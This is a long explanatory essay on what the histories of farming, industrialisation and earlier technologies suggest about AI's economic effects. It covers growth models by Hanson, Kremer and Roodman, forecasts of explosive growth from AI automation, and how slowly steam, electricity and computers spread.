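Averages over centuries are also a poor guide to the lives of people who lived through a change. Skeletons are the main evidence for how early farmers fared. Children who are hungry or often ill grow into shorter adults, and periods of stress leave grooves in their tooth enamel. Anaemia can make the skull porous, and some infections scar the bones.

Archaeologists broadly agree that early farmers had a narrower and poorer diet than the foragers before them, were shorter, caught more infectious diseases and did more repetitive work. One of the best-known cases is Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up maize farming around 1150 CE. George Armelagos and colleagues compared skeletons from before and after the change. Tooth enamel defects became about 50 per cent more common and signs of anaemia about four times as common, while estimated life expectancy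 at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

Skeletons are imperfect evidence of health, though. Illness scars bone only in people who survive it for a while, so an unscarred skeleton may belong to someone who died of it quickly. A fall in the average age at death can also result from more births, since a growing population has a larger share of young people. The effects of farming are also hard to separate from those of settling down, because some foragers lived in permanent villages, where infections spread more easily, before anyone planted crops.

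Worldwide, the evidence is less clear than at Dickson Mounds. Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* puts the average height of men before farming at 1.60 to 1.68 metres, and that of European men in later centuries at about 1.64 to 1.69. These ranges largely overlap, so they show no lasting loss of height. Archaeological estimates of foragers' life expectancy are close to 20 years, but modern hunter-gatherers live to about 35 on average, as Swedes did in the 18th century. One study of Neolithic skeletons from northern Egypt, cited by Muehlhauser, gives a life expectancy of 21 years. Farming therefore either shortened lives by more than a decade or made no difference, depending on which forager estimate is right.

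Karnofsky still guesses that life got worse for the average person, mainly for social reasons. Settled people can accumulate more wealth than nomads, and some used it to rule over others. Slavery seems to have existed in most early farming states, and he thinks violent deaths may have roughly doubled as people moved from nomadic to settled life. He is tentative about this because few studies separate nomadic foragers from settled ones.

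Even if farming made people worse off, it spread partly because farming families had more children. Mothers in a village didn't have to carry toddlers from camp to camp, and even small children could help in the fields. Better harvests then fed more people instead of feeding each person better. By one estimate, the world's population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 10 million by 7000 BCE.

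### Britain from 1780 to 1850

Economic historians have argued for generations about whether the first industrial workers gained or lost. The pessimists' best evidence on pay comes from Charles Feinstein, who found that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Maw notes in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* that such small gains probably didn't make up for the longer hours, let alone the damage to health.

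The economy grew much faster than wages. The economic historian Robert Allen called this gap *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12 per cent. Workers gained far less than landowners and manufacturers. From the middle of the nineteenth century, wages began to keep pace with output.

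Optimists reply that the national average combines two very different regions. Gregory Clark's figures for farm wages, which Maw also reports, show pay in the industrial north rising well above pay in the rural south after about 1770. British workers also earned far more than most workers in Asia. AIER, an American free-market institute, dates the rise in daily wages to 1840 at the latest and probably much earlier, and says yearly incomes rose sooner because work became steadier. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because if wages started rising only in 1840, the optimists' latest date, workers in the previous sixty years could have gained very little.

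AIER also draws on the historian Emma Griffin, who read 350 autobiographies by working people. Most of the writers believed that industry had improved things. John Bennett, a carpenter born in 1787, told his children that the working classes had never been so well off. These accounts are valuable because they record what people thought of the change, which wage data can't. But the writers were literate and had often lived to old age, so the sample excludes the children who died in the slums.

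Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales rose from about 25 years in 1721 to 41 in 1826, then stood at 40 in 1850. It varied widely by place. Around 1840 it was 45 in rural Surrey, 37 in London, 35 in Leeds, 26 in Liverpool and 25 in Manchester, the leading factory town. Manchester's figure was about the same as the national average in 1721. Factories were not the only cause, since cities had been deadly since ancient Rome, but industry drew people into cities much faster than sewers were built.

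British men also became shorter on average during this period, but heights are weaker evidence because most of the measurements come from army recruits or people receiving charity. If better wages elsewhere kept taller, healthier men out of the army, recruits would have become shorter even if British men in general did not.

People who moved to the factory towns therefore tended to earn more and die younger. Whether this left them worse off depends on how much income a person would give up for extra years of life, and on what would have happened to a fast-growing population without industry. Maw points out that the largest gains in life expectancy came later, mostly through public health, medicine, diet and education. Life expectancy reached 60 in the 1920s, after the first factory workers had died.

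### Would AI's harmful phase last a year?

Manheim (2026), in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, uses this record to argue against people who expect AI to be harmless because it will spread like earlier technologies. He accepts that farming and industry helped people in the long run, but claims that both at first harmed most of the people directly affected, and that people alive today have good reason to care about that initial period. He doesn't find early benefits reassuring either, because farming began by providing more food and industry by providing jobs and cheap goods, and the worst effects came later.

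Some of Manheim's evidence is weak. He writes that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, which is far too high, since most manufacturing still took place in homes and small workshops. To go beyond his two main cases, he had ChatGPT list the five largest technological transformations and then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had hurt most people in the short run. It made such a case for writing, iron, and the combination of electricity with computing. When he had earlier asked a more neutral question about short-term effects, it listed only benefits. Manheim discloses this and admits that his later question was leading, but a chatbot's ability to make a case on request is little evidence that the case is right.

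He also names exceptions that helped people from the start, including vaccines, sanitation, infection control and perhaps refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles. He argues that these do good directly, whereas technologies that change how people produce or organise things tend to strengthen those who already have power. AI would belong to the second group. This explanation is more useful than the historical pattern alone because it gives people something to watch for.

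One reader of Manheim's essay doubted that early societies had enough iron for it to change most lives, for better or worse. The reader also pointed out that child labour was normal long before factories, because families were too poor to do without it. This objection is fair, because the harm a cotton mill did to a child depends on how much worse it was than the work the child would have done otherwise. The reader further argued that electricity and telephones helped people as soon as they were connected and did little harm to those still waiting. Manheim conceded that electricity was arguable, but called it a far smaller revolution than industry. He stood by his claim about pollution, since there is plenty of data on the damage in places that industrialised early.

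Another reader defended farming on the grounds that it allowed many more people to live. Manheim replied that this is no comfort to people whose lives are about to get worse. The two are answering different questions, because a larger population may make the world better overall without making anyone in it better off.

Manheim also tries to estimate how long a bad period might last. He suggests that farming's harmful phase lasted about 10,000 years and industry's closer to 100, or about a hundredth as long. If the trend continues, AI's harmful phase may last about one year, an "annus horribilis" (terrible year).

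The forecast depends heavily on the dates. If farming's bad phase lasted *a* years and industry's lasted *b*, AI's would last *b*² ÷ *a* years. If industry's ran only from 1780 to 1840, *b* is 60 and AI's bad phase shrinks to about four months. With 150 years for industry and 5,000 for farming, it grows to four and a half years. Nobody knows either number well enough to choose between these forecasts.

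Manheim's rule that each phase shrinks by the same proportion also rests on only two points, and a curve that levels off at a few decades would fit them too. There is some reason to expect it to level off. Britain's harmful phase ended partly because people built sewers and passed laws, including the Public Health Act of 1875, and faster technology doesn't obviously make parliaments pass laws faster. The rule also leaves out the other items on Manheim's list. If electricity's harmful phase was close to zero, the phases don't follow the progression from 10,000 to 100 to 1.

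Another problem with the 10,000-year figure for farming is that it mainly measures the gap between two revolutions, rather than how long people took to adjust to farming. By this reckoning, farming's bad phase ended when industry raised living standards. By the same logic, AI's harmful phase would last until some later revolution ended it.

Manheim acknowledges that his sample is tiny and raises the reference class problem himself. If, by 2040, superintelligent AI exists and enthusiasts agree that things have turned out at least moderately well, he gives odds of 2 to 1 that people will also widely agree that AI did more harm than good for some period along the way. He cares more about how bad such a period gets than how long it lasts. A society can recover from a year of unemployment and riots, but a year is also long enough for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

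### What the measurements leave out

Slavery is probably the most serious gap in Muehlhauser's six measures. GDP per person could rise smoothly through decades in which millions of people were enslaved. Muehlhauser thought the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, and he tried to estimate it by collecting scholars' figures for particular regions and filling gaps with figures from similar places. At first he expected the curve to match the others, because few states abolished slavery before about 1775 and most did so afterwards. Then he learned that serfdom had largely replaced slavery in northern Europe by the late Middle Ages, and later that slavery had flourished in the Islamic world over the same centuries and that many serfs were hardly freer than slaves. He gave up partway without settling the question.

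Muehlhauser also found no long-run data on how people felt about their lives. People today who live in conditions like those before industrialisation tend to report low satisfaction, which suggests that people in the past were unhappy. But people also get used to their circumstances, and those who had never known anything better may have minded less. Muehlhauser thinks people in the past could have been either happy or unhappy. This matters for AI because people could easily become richer without becoming more content. If machines did most of the work, incomes might rise sharply while people lost the sense that anyone needed them.

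Muehlhauser leaves animals out of the figures for simplicity, but farming gave people control over the lives of other species, and industry let them raise and kill animals in far greater numbers. Anyone who gives much weight to animal suffering might reasonably see the last two centuries as a disaster.

Muehlhauser's list of the deadliest events also leaves out slow disasters. It covers only events that lasted three decades or less, so it omits the European conquest of the Americas, which killed most of the native population over a much longer period.

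Finally, these measurements exist only because people survived to make them. In *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Morris observes that collapses have become larger over time, yet societies have recovered from them faster. He explains that no collapse has ever covered the whole planet, so places outside it always remained intact. A worldwide catastrophe would leave no such places, so the speed of past recoveries is poor evidence about what would follow one.

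## Long-run growth statistics: do they point to another acceleration?

Farming and industry made the world economy larger and also seem to have made it grow faster. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Early farmers probably took close to a thousand years to double theirs, and foragers took far longer. If growth has jumped before, it may jump again, and several researchers have tried to estimate from past growth how large the next jump could be and when it might come.

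Long-run growth statistics usually measure gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Nobody calculated GWP before modern times, so DeLong (1998), also the source of Muehlhauser's figures for GDP per person, estimated earlier values from population. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so world output was roughly population multiplied by a small and nearly constant income. One widely used series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people producing $400 each (in 1990 dollars), or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

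For most of history, then, output figures are population figures in another form, so they can't be more accurate. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, all six main candidate datasets for past population rest on "educated guess-work".

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, the earliest for two million BCE. In each of his growth modes, output takes a fixed time to double. A new mode begins as a tiny part of the economy, but because it doubles more often, it eventually outgrows the old one and determines how fast the whole economy grows.

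His simplest model adds the modes together. It needs four, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and its average error is 1.8 per cent. The 58-year mode corresponds to nothing obvious in history and seems to be there only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry.

Hanson therefore combined the modes with a formula that allows fast or slow switches, where x and y are the outputs of an old and a new mode:

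C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper. If *a* is below 1, the two modes reinforce each other and the change is gradual. With this formula, three modes are enough, and the average error falls slightly, to 1.7 per cent.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
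| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | About 155 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | About 245 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | About 145 times |

Hanson treats the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as the growth mode before hunting. The fitted value of *a* is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. The difference is plausible, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

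Hanson predicts the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up will resemble one of the earlier three, which were factors of 155, 245 and 145. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, so the next mode's would be about 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be about 67 million times larger after a year.

The narrow range is less precise than it looks because it comes from only three ratios, one of which concerns brains rather than economies. It also depends on the choice of formula. The plain sum fits almost as well, and the same method then gives a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

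The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also partly a projection. It implies growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson's explanation is that the world is still in the middle of a slow transition. But his formula puts growth halfway between the old and new modes' rates in the year when the new mode draws level with the old one, which would have meant about 5.7 per cent in 2020. Actual growth averaged about 3.7 per cent between 2000 and 2019.

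The method is worse at predicting dates. If the industrial economy had grown by the same factor as the hunting or farming economy did before the next mode began, its successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also fitted his preferred model to the data up to 1900 and found that it predicted 22-fold growth in the 20th century, when the actual figure was 37-fold, although the plain sum came very close. He revised the paper substantially in October 2000, and in another version of the abstract he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

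His account of how a mode takes over is probably more useful than the forecast. At any time some sectors grow much faster than the whole economy, and nearly all of them slow down once they outgrow what the rest of the economy can support. Very rarely, one keeps growing at its own pace and speeds up the rest of the economy. Scientific publishing may have been an early sign of the last takeover, since the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

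### One long acceleration

Other researchers think there was one long acceleration rather than separate modes, with the world economy growing faster as it got larger. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a curve of world population and, presumably as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date it would become infinite.

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave the curve an economic explanation. Suppose output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is less than 1 because land is scarce and each extra farmer adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as population rises. If people have more children whenever income is above subsistence, better technology leads to more people rather than richer people. Suppose also that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something,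 and that everyone can use any invention. With twice as many people, technology then improves twice as fast. Population grows in step with technology, so its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. He found that the growth rate was proportional to population raised to a power between about 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the method. The simple model requires a power of exactly 1.

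Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applies a more general equation to world product since 10,000 BCE:

g = s·y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is world product and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate stays constant. If B is positive, bigger economies grow faster. Kremer's simple model corresponds to a B of 1. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast.

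If B is positive, output becomes infinite in a finite time. When y grows at rate g, y^B grows at rate B·g, and so does g. This means dg/dt = B·g², so 1/g falls by B every year. The growth rate becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, which takes 1/(B·g) years. With growth of 3 per cent and a B of 0.55, that is 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years.

Roodman's median date of 2047 is much sooner because his model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy. Under the formula, an explosion in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019, roughly twice the world economy's actual rate that year.

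Output can't become infinite, so the equation must fail somewhere before that point. Roodman compares the equation to classical physics, which works well until speeds approach that of light. His equation treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt. With those delays included, output becomes very large but not infinite. The equation also leaves out natural resources. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the technical version, adds them, and the explosion can then turn into a collapse as the economy uses them up.

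The last half-century is a more direct problem for the model. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Output growth has held up better, partly because countries such as China were catching up with richer ones, but since about 1970 it has been slower and steadier than the model implies. Earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, but nobody knows whether this one will.

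Roodman also added random shocks, to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and ran the model 10,000 times. Practically every run exploded eventually, but the shocks changed the timing enormously. Of the runs starting from 10,000 BCE, one exploded before 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. For runs starting from 2019, Roodman puts the median date at 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way. The dates of single runs vary more widely than that because each run gets different shocks. All these estimates assume that the equation is correct, and the main reason to doubt the date is that it may not be.

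One of his tests suggests that the model is wrong in an important way. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though he updated the model with the earlier data each time. The four figures since 1990 were all low. These highs and lows come in clusters, whereas they should have been scattered at random if the industrial revolution had been an ordinary fluctuation. The 19th century therefore looks like a real break with the past, as Hanson's modes imply.

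### How much the ancient figures can bear

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources behind these curves and found almost no evidence that growth was already accelerating in this way before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

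Modest errors in such figures can make a slowdown look like an acceleration. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. On those numbers, annual population growth rose from about 0.037 per cent before 1 CE to 0.061 per cent after it. If there were 255 million people in 1 CE, 50 per cent more than in Kremer's table, growth fell from about 0.042 per cent to 0.034 per cent. Some estimates for that date are as high as 300 million.

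Garfinkel thinks the evidence fits a one-off change at least as well. On this view, growth was slow and irregular for thousands of years, then rose to a new level over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Archaeologists sometimes use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough guide to population, and these counts show separate surges in different regions, often around the start of intensive farming. Farming societies also differed from industrial ones in ways that could easily affect growth. They got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles, moved goods no faster than wind and animals allowed, and had no organised research.

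Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above zero. He is right that any positive B eventually produces an explosion. But Garfinkel's fit to population data up to 1700 gave a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so those data can't rule out zero. The size of B also matters because it affects how soon the explosion would come. With a B of 0.1 and growth of 3 per cent, it would be 333 years away.

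Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over. He added that the episodic view also allows for much faster growth, since Hanson holds it and expects a future economy that doubles in weeks.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, conceded to Garfinkel that the population figures between 1 and 1500 CE are probably too unreliable to use, but he still preferred the smooth curve. He argued that a model with three separate modes has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is false, yet it fits badly after 1500, when the data are more reliable and growth kept increasing for centuries. He added that if people believe in sudden revolutions because of historians' stories, those stories may be no better founded than the population guesses. Garfinkel answered that a single slow transition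 could produce the same rise after 1500, and that the one-time arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas probably accounts for some of it.

Christiano concluded only that growth may speed up again, as it sometimes has before, and that people shouldn't assume the future will resemble the last few decades. Garfinkel's findings weaken the case for expecting a growth explosion soon but leave Christiano's conclusion mostly intact. Neither thinks the ancient figures can settle the matter, so a forecast has to depend on why growth sped up and whether the same cause could operate again.

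### More people, more ideas

The leading explanation starts with people's ability to share an idea without using it up. Any number of farmers can use the same plough design at once, though only one can use a particular plough. Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If the first three double and technology stays the same, output doubles, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, each copy also becomes twice as productive, and output quadruples. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. Tripling every input raises output ninefold, from 4 to 36. Growth speeds up because higher output adds more to every input, including technology.

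Kremer also found evidence for this explanation that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last Ice Age separated several populations from one another for thousands of years. Across five regions, ranging from Africa, Europe and Asia combined to Flinders Island near Tasmania, the order of technological development in 1500 exactly matched the order of starting populations. A match like this would occur by chance once in 120 times. But larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the only cause.

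Population can't be the whole explanation, or China and India would have industrialised first. Kremer allows for this by supposing that richer people may be more inventive. Charles Jones's *Growth Over the Very Long Run* (1999) models the same link between people and ideas but also gives property rights an important role, because people have less reason to invent if they can't profit from it.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains why growth stopped accelerating. Before about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Then families in the industrial countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output went into higher incomes and better education instead of larger populations, which broke the loop. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year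 since then, with no sign of speeding up.

A rival explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that useful ideas became harder to find. They did, as shown by growth staying flat for decades while the number of researchers multiplied. But Davidson thinks falling birth rates mattered more. In the models he works through, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output, even with ideas getting harder to find at the rate economists have measured. His account also implies that if growth depends on an expanding number of researchers, it should slow later this century as population growth does, unless something else takes over the research.

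### Growth models with AI in them

AI could restore the feedback that once accelerated growth. If AI systems can do the work of researchers and other workers, a richer economy can build more of them, just as a richer farming society could feed more people. More ideas would again lead to more output, more output to more workers, and more workers to more ideas. This is the strongest reason to expect a new acceleration because it doesn't depend on uncertain population estimates for dates as early as 5000 BCE.

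Davidson calls growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. In 2021, he estimated a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if someone built AI robots that could do any job more cheaply than a person. AI has improved very quickly since then, which makes it more likely that such systems will exist but gives little evidence of how they would affect growth.

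He gives little weight to the objection that 30 per cent growth is far outside anything ever seen, because someone in 1400 could have said the same about the 3 per cent growth of 1900. He takes more seriously the work of the economist William Nordhaus, who searched economic statistics for early signs of a growth explosion, found none, and concluded in 2021 that one was unlikely within about twenty years. He also worries that physical experiments, mining, transport or regulation could hold growth back, though he thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that they would keep it below 30 per cent.

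In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) are somewhat more optimistic and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They offer three calculations, each with its own assumptions. Both later helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs.

One of them quantifies the ideas loop, estimating from American data that each doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent (a factor of 2^0.32). If doubling all the machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^β, then doubling those and research together multiplies it by 2^(β + 0.32). Growth speeds up if output more than doubles, so β needs to exceed only 0.68. A β of 1 would mean that a second copy of the economy produces as much as the first, so growth could speed up even if shortages of land or energy made the second copy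 produce considerably less. This calculation assumes that AI can replace people in practically every kind of work, including research.

The next calculation assumes no new technology. If AI workers are cheap enough, the economy can grow explosively just by building more of them. Each must cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second, and at 2023 prices the hardware to match it costs about $15,000 per worker. A savings rate of 20 per cent, which is ordinary for a rich country, is then enough. But if the brain does 10^16 calculations per second, which is also a respectable estimate, the cost rises to $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would lower the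 savings rate needed. The estimate excludes the price of robot bodies.

It's also doubtful that more workers without better technology would make anyone much richer, since a second identical haircut is worth little. The paper's reply is that most people would gain enormously from living as the richest people in their country already do, and that this requires no inventions.

### Weak links

The most serious objection is that a few hard-to-automate tasks could hold back the rest of the economy. A house still needs an electrician, for example, even if its walls cost nothing to build. Charles Jones and other economists call such tasks *weak links*. Davidson discusses a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which a single essential task that can't be automated prevents explosive growth in the long run, however productive the rest of the economy becomes.

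The third calculation in Erdil and Besiroglu is of how much output rises on the way to that limit. Suppose AI makes every task practically free except for a share f, and all the remaining workers and machines move to those tasks. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number. The more negative ρ is, the worse tasks substitute for one another and the tighter the bottleneck. The formula gives the following increases.

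| Share of tasks AI can't do cheaply | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 | No substitution at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 50 per cent | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 25 per cent | 16 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 10 per cent | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |

Automating the first half of the work adds little, and most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. This may be one reason AI can impress its users long before it affects growth figures. Once AI does nine-tenths of the work, output can rise tenfold even if the remaining tasks limit it as much as possible.

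Whether such an increase counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise means growth above 30 per cent a year only if it happens within about 17 years, and a tenfold rise only if it happens within about nine. A tenfold rise over fifty years would mean growth of less than 5 per cent a year.

Nobody knows f or ρ well. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for ρ, −1.2 to −0.14, from studies of how easily machines replace workers in the American economy as a whole. Individual tasks, such as the electrician's, may be much harder to do without. They also acknowledge that nothing in this calculation requires f to fall below 25 per cent, and that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. That is fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force, so AI labour was still far from "practically free".

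People may also create weak links on purpose, for example by requiring a human doctor or judge. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and their best historical evidence is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted the export of machinery, but between the 1780s and the 1840s smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Those laws were meant to stop foreigners from industrialising, however, and British firms were free to use the machines at home. A country whose voters want to keep human doctors would be restricting its own use of the technology, though it may come under pressure if its rivals grow much faster.

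### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a narrower claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They base this on a comparison of how fast human and AI research effort can grow. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the number of AI systems at work can grow about 25-fold a year.

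AI's rapid growth adds little to total research effort while AI's share of that effort is small. Suppose AI comes to contribute as much as all human researchers, one unit each. If their growth rates hold, a year later humans contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has risen 13-fold. This estimate leaves out any improvement in how clever the systems are, which could make the increase larger.

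Progress grows more slowly than research effort because ideas get harder to find. The figure Erdil and Besiroglu use implies that a 25-fold increase in research effort eventually raises productivity about 2.8-fold. That is still roughly the gain from a century of growth at 1 per cent a year, so the claim holds even with quite steep diminishing returns.

It is more vulnerable to bottlenecks in research. Much of science consists of growing cells, running trials and building equipment, and a study of ageing in mice would still have to wait for the mice to age, even with 25 times as many thinkers. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and expect much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics. Hanson's warning about fast-growing sectors also applies, because nearly all of them slow down when the wider economy can't supply what they need. AI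 already does part of the research at the companies that build it, but those companies depend on chip factories and power stations that take years to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stop them, probably within a decade. AI would therefore have to reach the level of human researchers before then for the 25-fold rate to last.

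To show what such a pace would mean, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. People would land on the moon in 1929. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. The people making the decisions would think no faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

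## How earlier technologies spread, and how AI is spreading

Even if AI produced a century of inventions in ten years, people would still have to find uses for them and learn to work with them. With steam, electricity and computers, that took decades. Economic historians have measured these delays fairly well, and many researchers expect AI to follow the same course. The history supports this expectation only if the causes of the earlier delays also apply to AI.

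### Steam, electricity and computers

By 1712 Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of an English coal mine, and in 1769 James Watt patented a much more efficient one. Both engines burned so much coal that they were economical mainly where coal was cheap, and a mill on a good river could run on water power instead. In 1800 British steam engines supplied about 35,000 horsepower and water about 120,000, and steam did not catch up until about 1830.

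In 2004 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker, counting both the engines that firms bought and the savings from better designs. By his estimate, steam added 0.01 percentage points a year between 1760 and 1800, 0.02 between 1800 and 1830, and 0.20 between 1830 and 1850. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's patent. By then high-pressure engines used far less coal. Much of the gain came from railways, which had needed inventions of their own.

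The best-known study of how electricity spread is a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David on why American factories took so long to benefit from it. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Builders stacked the floors to keep the shafts short. Many owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the old shafts, which saved little. The large savings came when every machine had its own small motor. Firms could then arrange a factory on a single floor in the order of the work, put up a lighter building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

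Making full use of electric motors usually meant building a new factory, while the old ones still made money. It also required cheap power from large generating stations, and engineers and architects who knew how to design the new factories. In 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in London and New York, electric motors drove less than 5 per cent of American factory machinery. By 1920 they drove about half. Manufacturing productivity then grew unusually fast, and the economist Paul David credits the spread of motors with about half of the acceleration.

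David was writing about factories because of a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David used the comparison to argue that the gains would take time, and later growth supported him. Annual growth in American output per hour rose from about 1.5 per cent between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3 per cent between 1995 and 2004, partly because of computers, before slowing again. Firms had to reorganise for computers too. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that investors valued each dollar of an American firm's computers at about ten dollars, apparently because of the new procedures and skills that came with them.

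| Technology | Starting point | Wide use | Clear effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | About 1830, level with water power | 1850 to 1870 |
| Electricity, US factories | First central power stations, 1882 | About 1920, half of factory machinery | 1920s |
| Computers, US | First microprocessor, 1971 | Mid-1990s, about half of workers | 1995 to 2004 |

Counted this way, the delay before each technology raised productivity fell from about 80 years to 40 and then to 25, mostly because of the starting dates chosen. If the count for computers starts with the first commercial machines in 1951, the delay was about 44 years, longer than for electricity. The trend is therefore a weak basis for expecting AI to raise productivity within 15 years.

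The causes of delays in adopting earlier technologies are a better guide to how AI will spread than the length of those delays. Firms had to wait for further inventions, keep old equipment until it wore out, and learn to organise work differently. Old equipment should delay AI less, but firms still have to redesign work and learn when to trust its results.

### Two views of how AI will spread

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, concludes from histories like these that AI is starting to become a general-purpose technology. Such technologies transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and unevenly, because they face many obstacles. But Garfinkel also concludes that if AI eventually replaced human labour in most domains, the change would be unusually profound, and the closest precedents would be the Neolithic Revolution (the adoption of farming) and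 the Industrial Revolution.

The two conclusions are compatible because people had to put motors and computers to use, and overcoming most of the obstacles in David's account took human work. AI that could do that work would be a different case. Still, Garfinkel's second conclusion is about how much would change, not how fast, and farming is not a precedent for rapid change.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a fuller account of why AI should spread slowly. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and divides technological progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates these stages with legal work. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan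 also separates early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps, from the later stage in which people adapt to the technology.

Each stage has its own pace, and a breakthrough in the first does little to speed up the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI to lag decades behind its capabilities where mistakes can kill people, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit how fast it can spread. Hospitals have reason to be cautious. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, the program missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that exam and benchmark scores predict economic impact, because the scores measure progress in methods, not how useful a product is.

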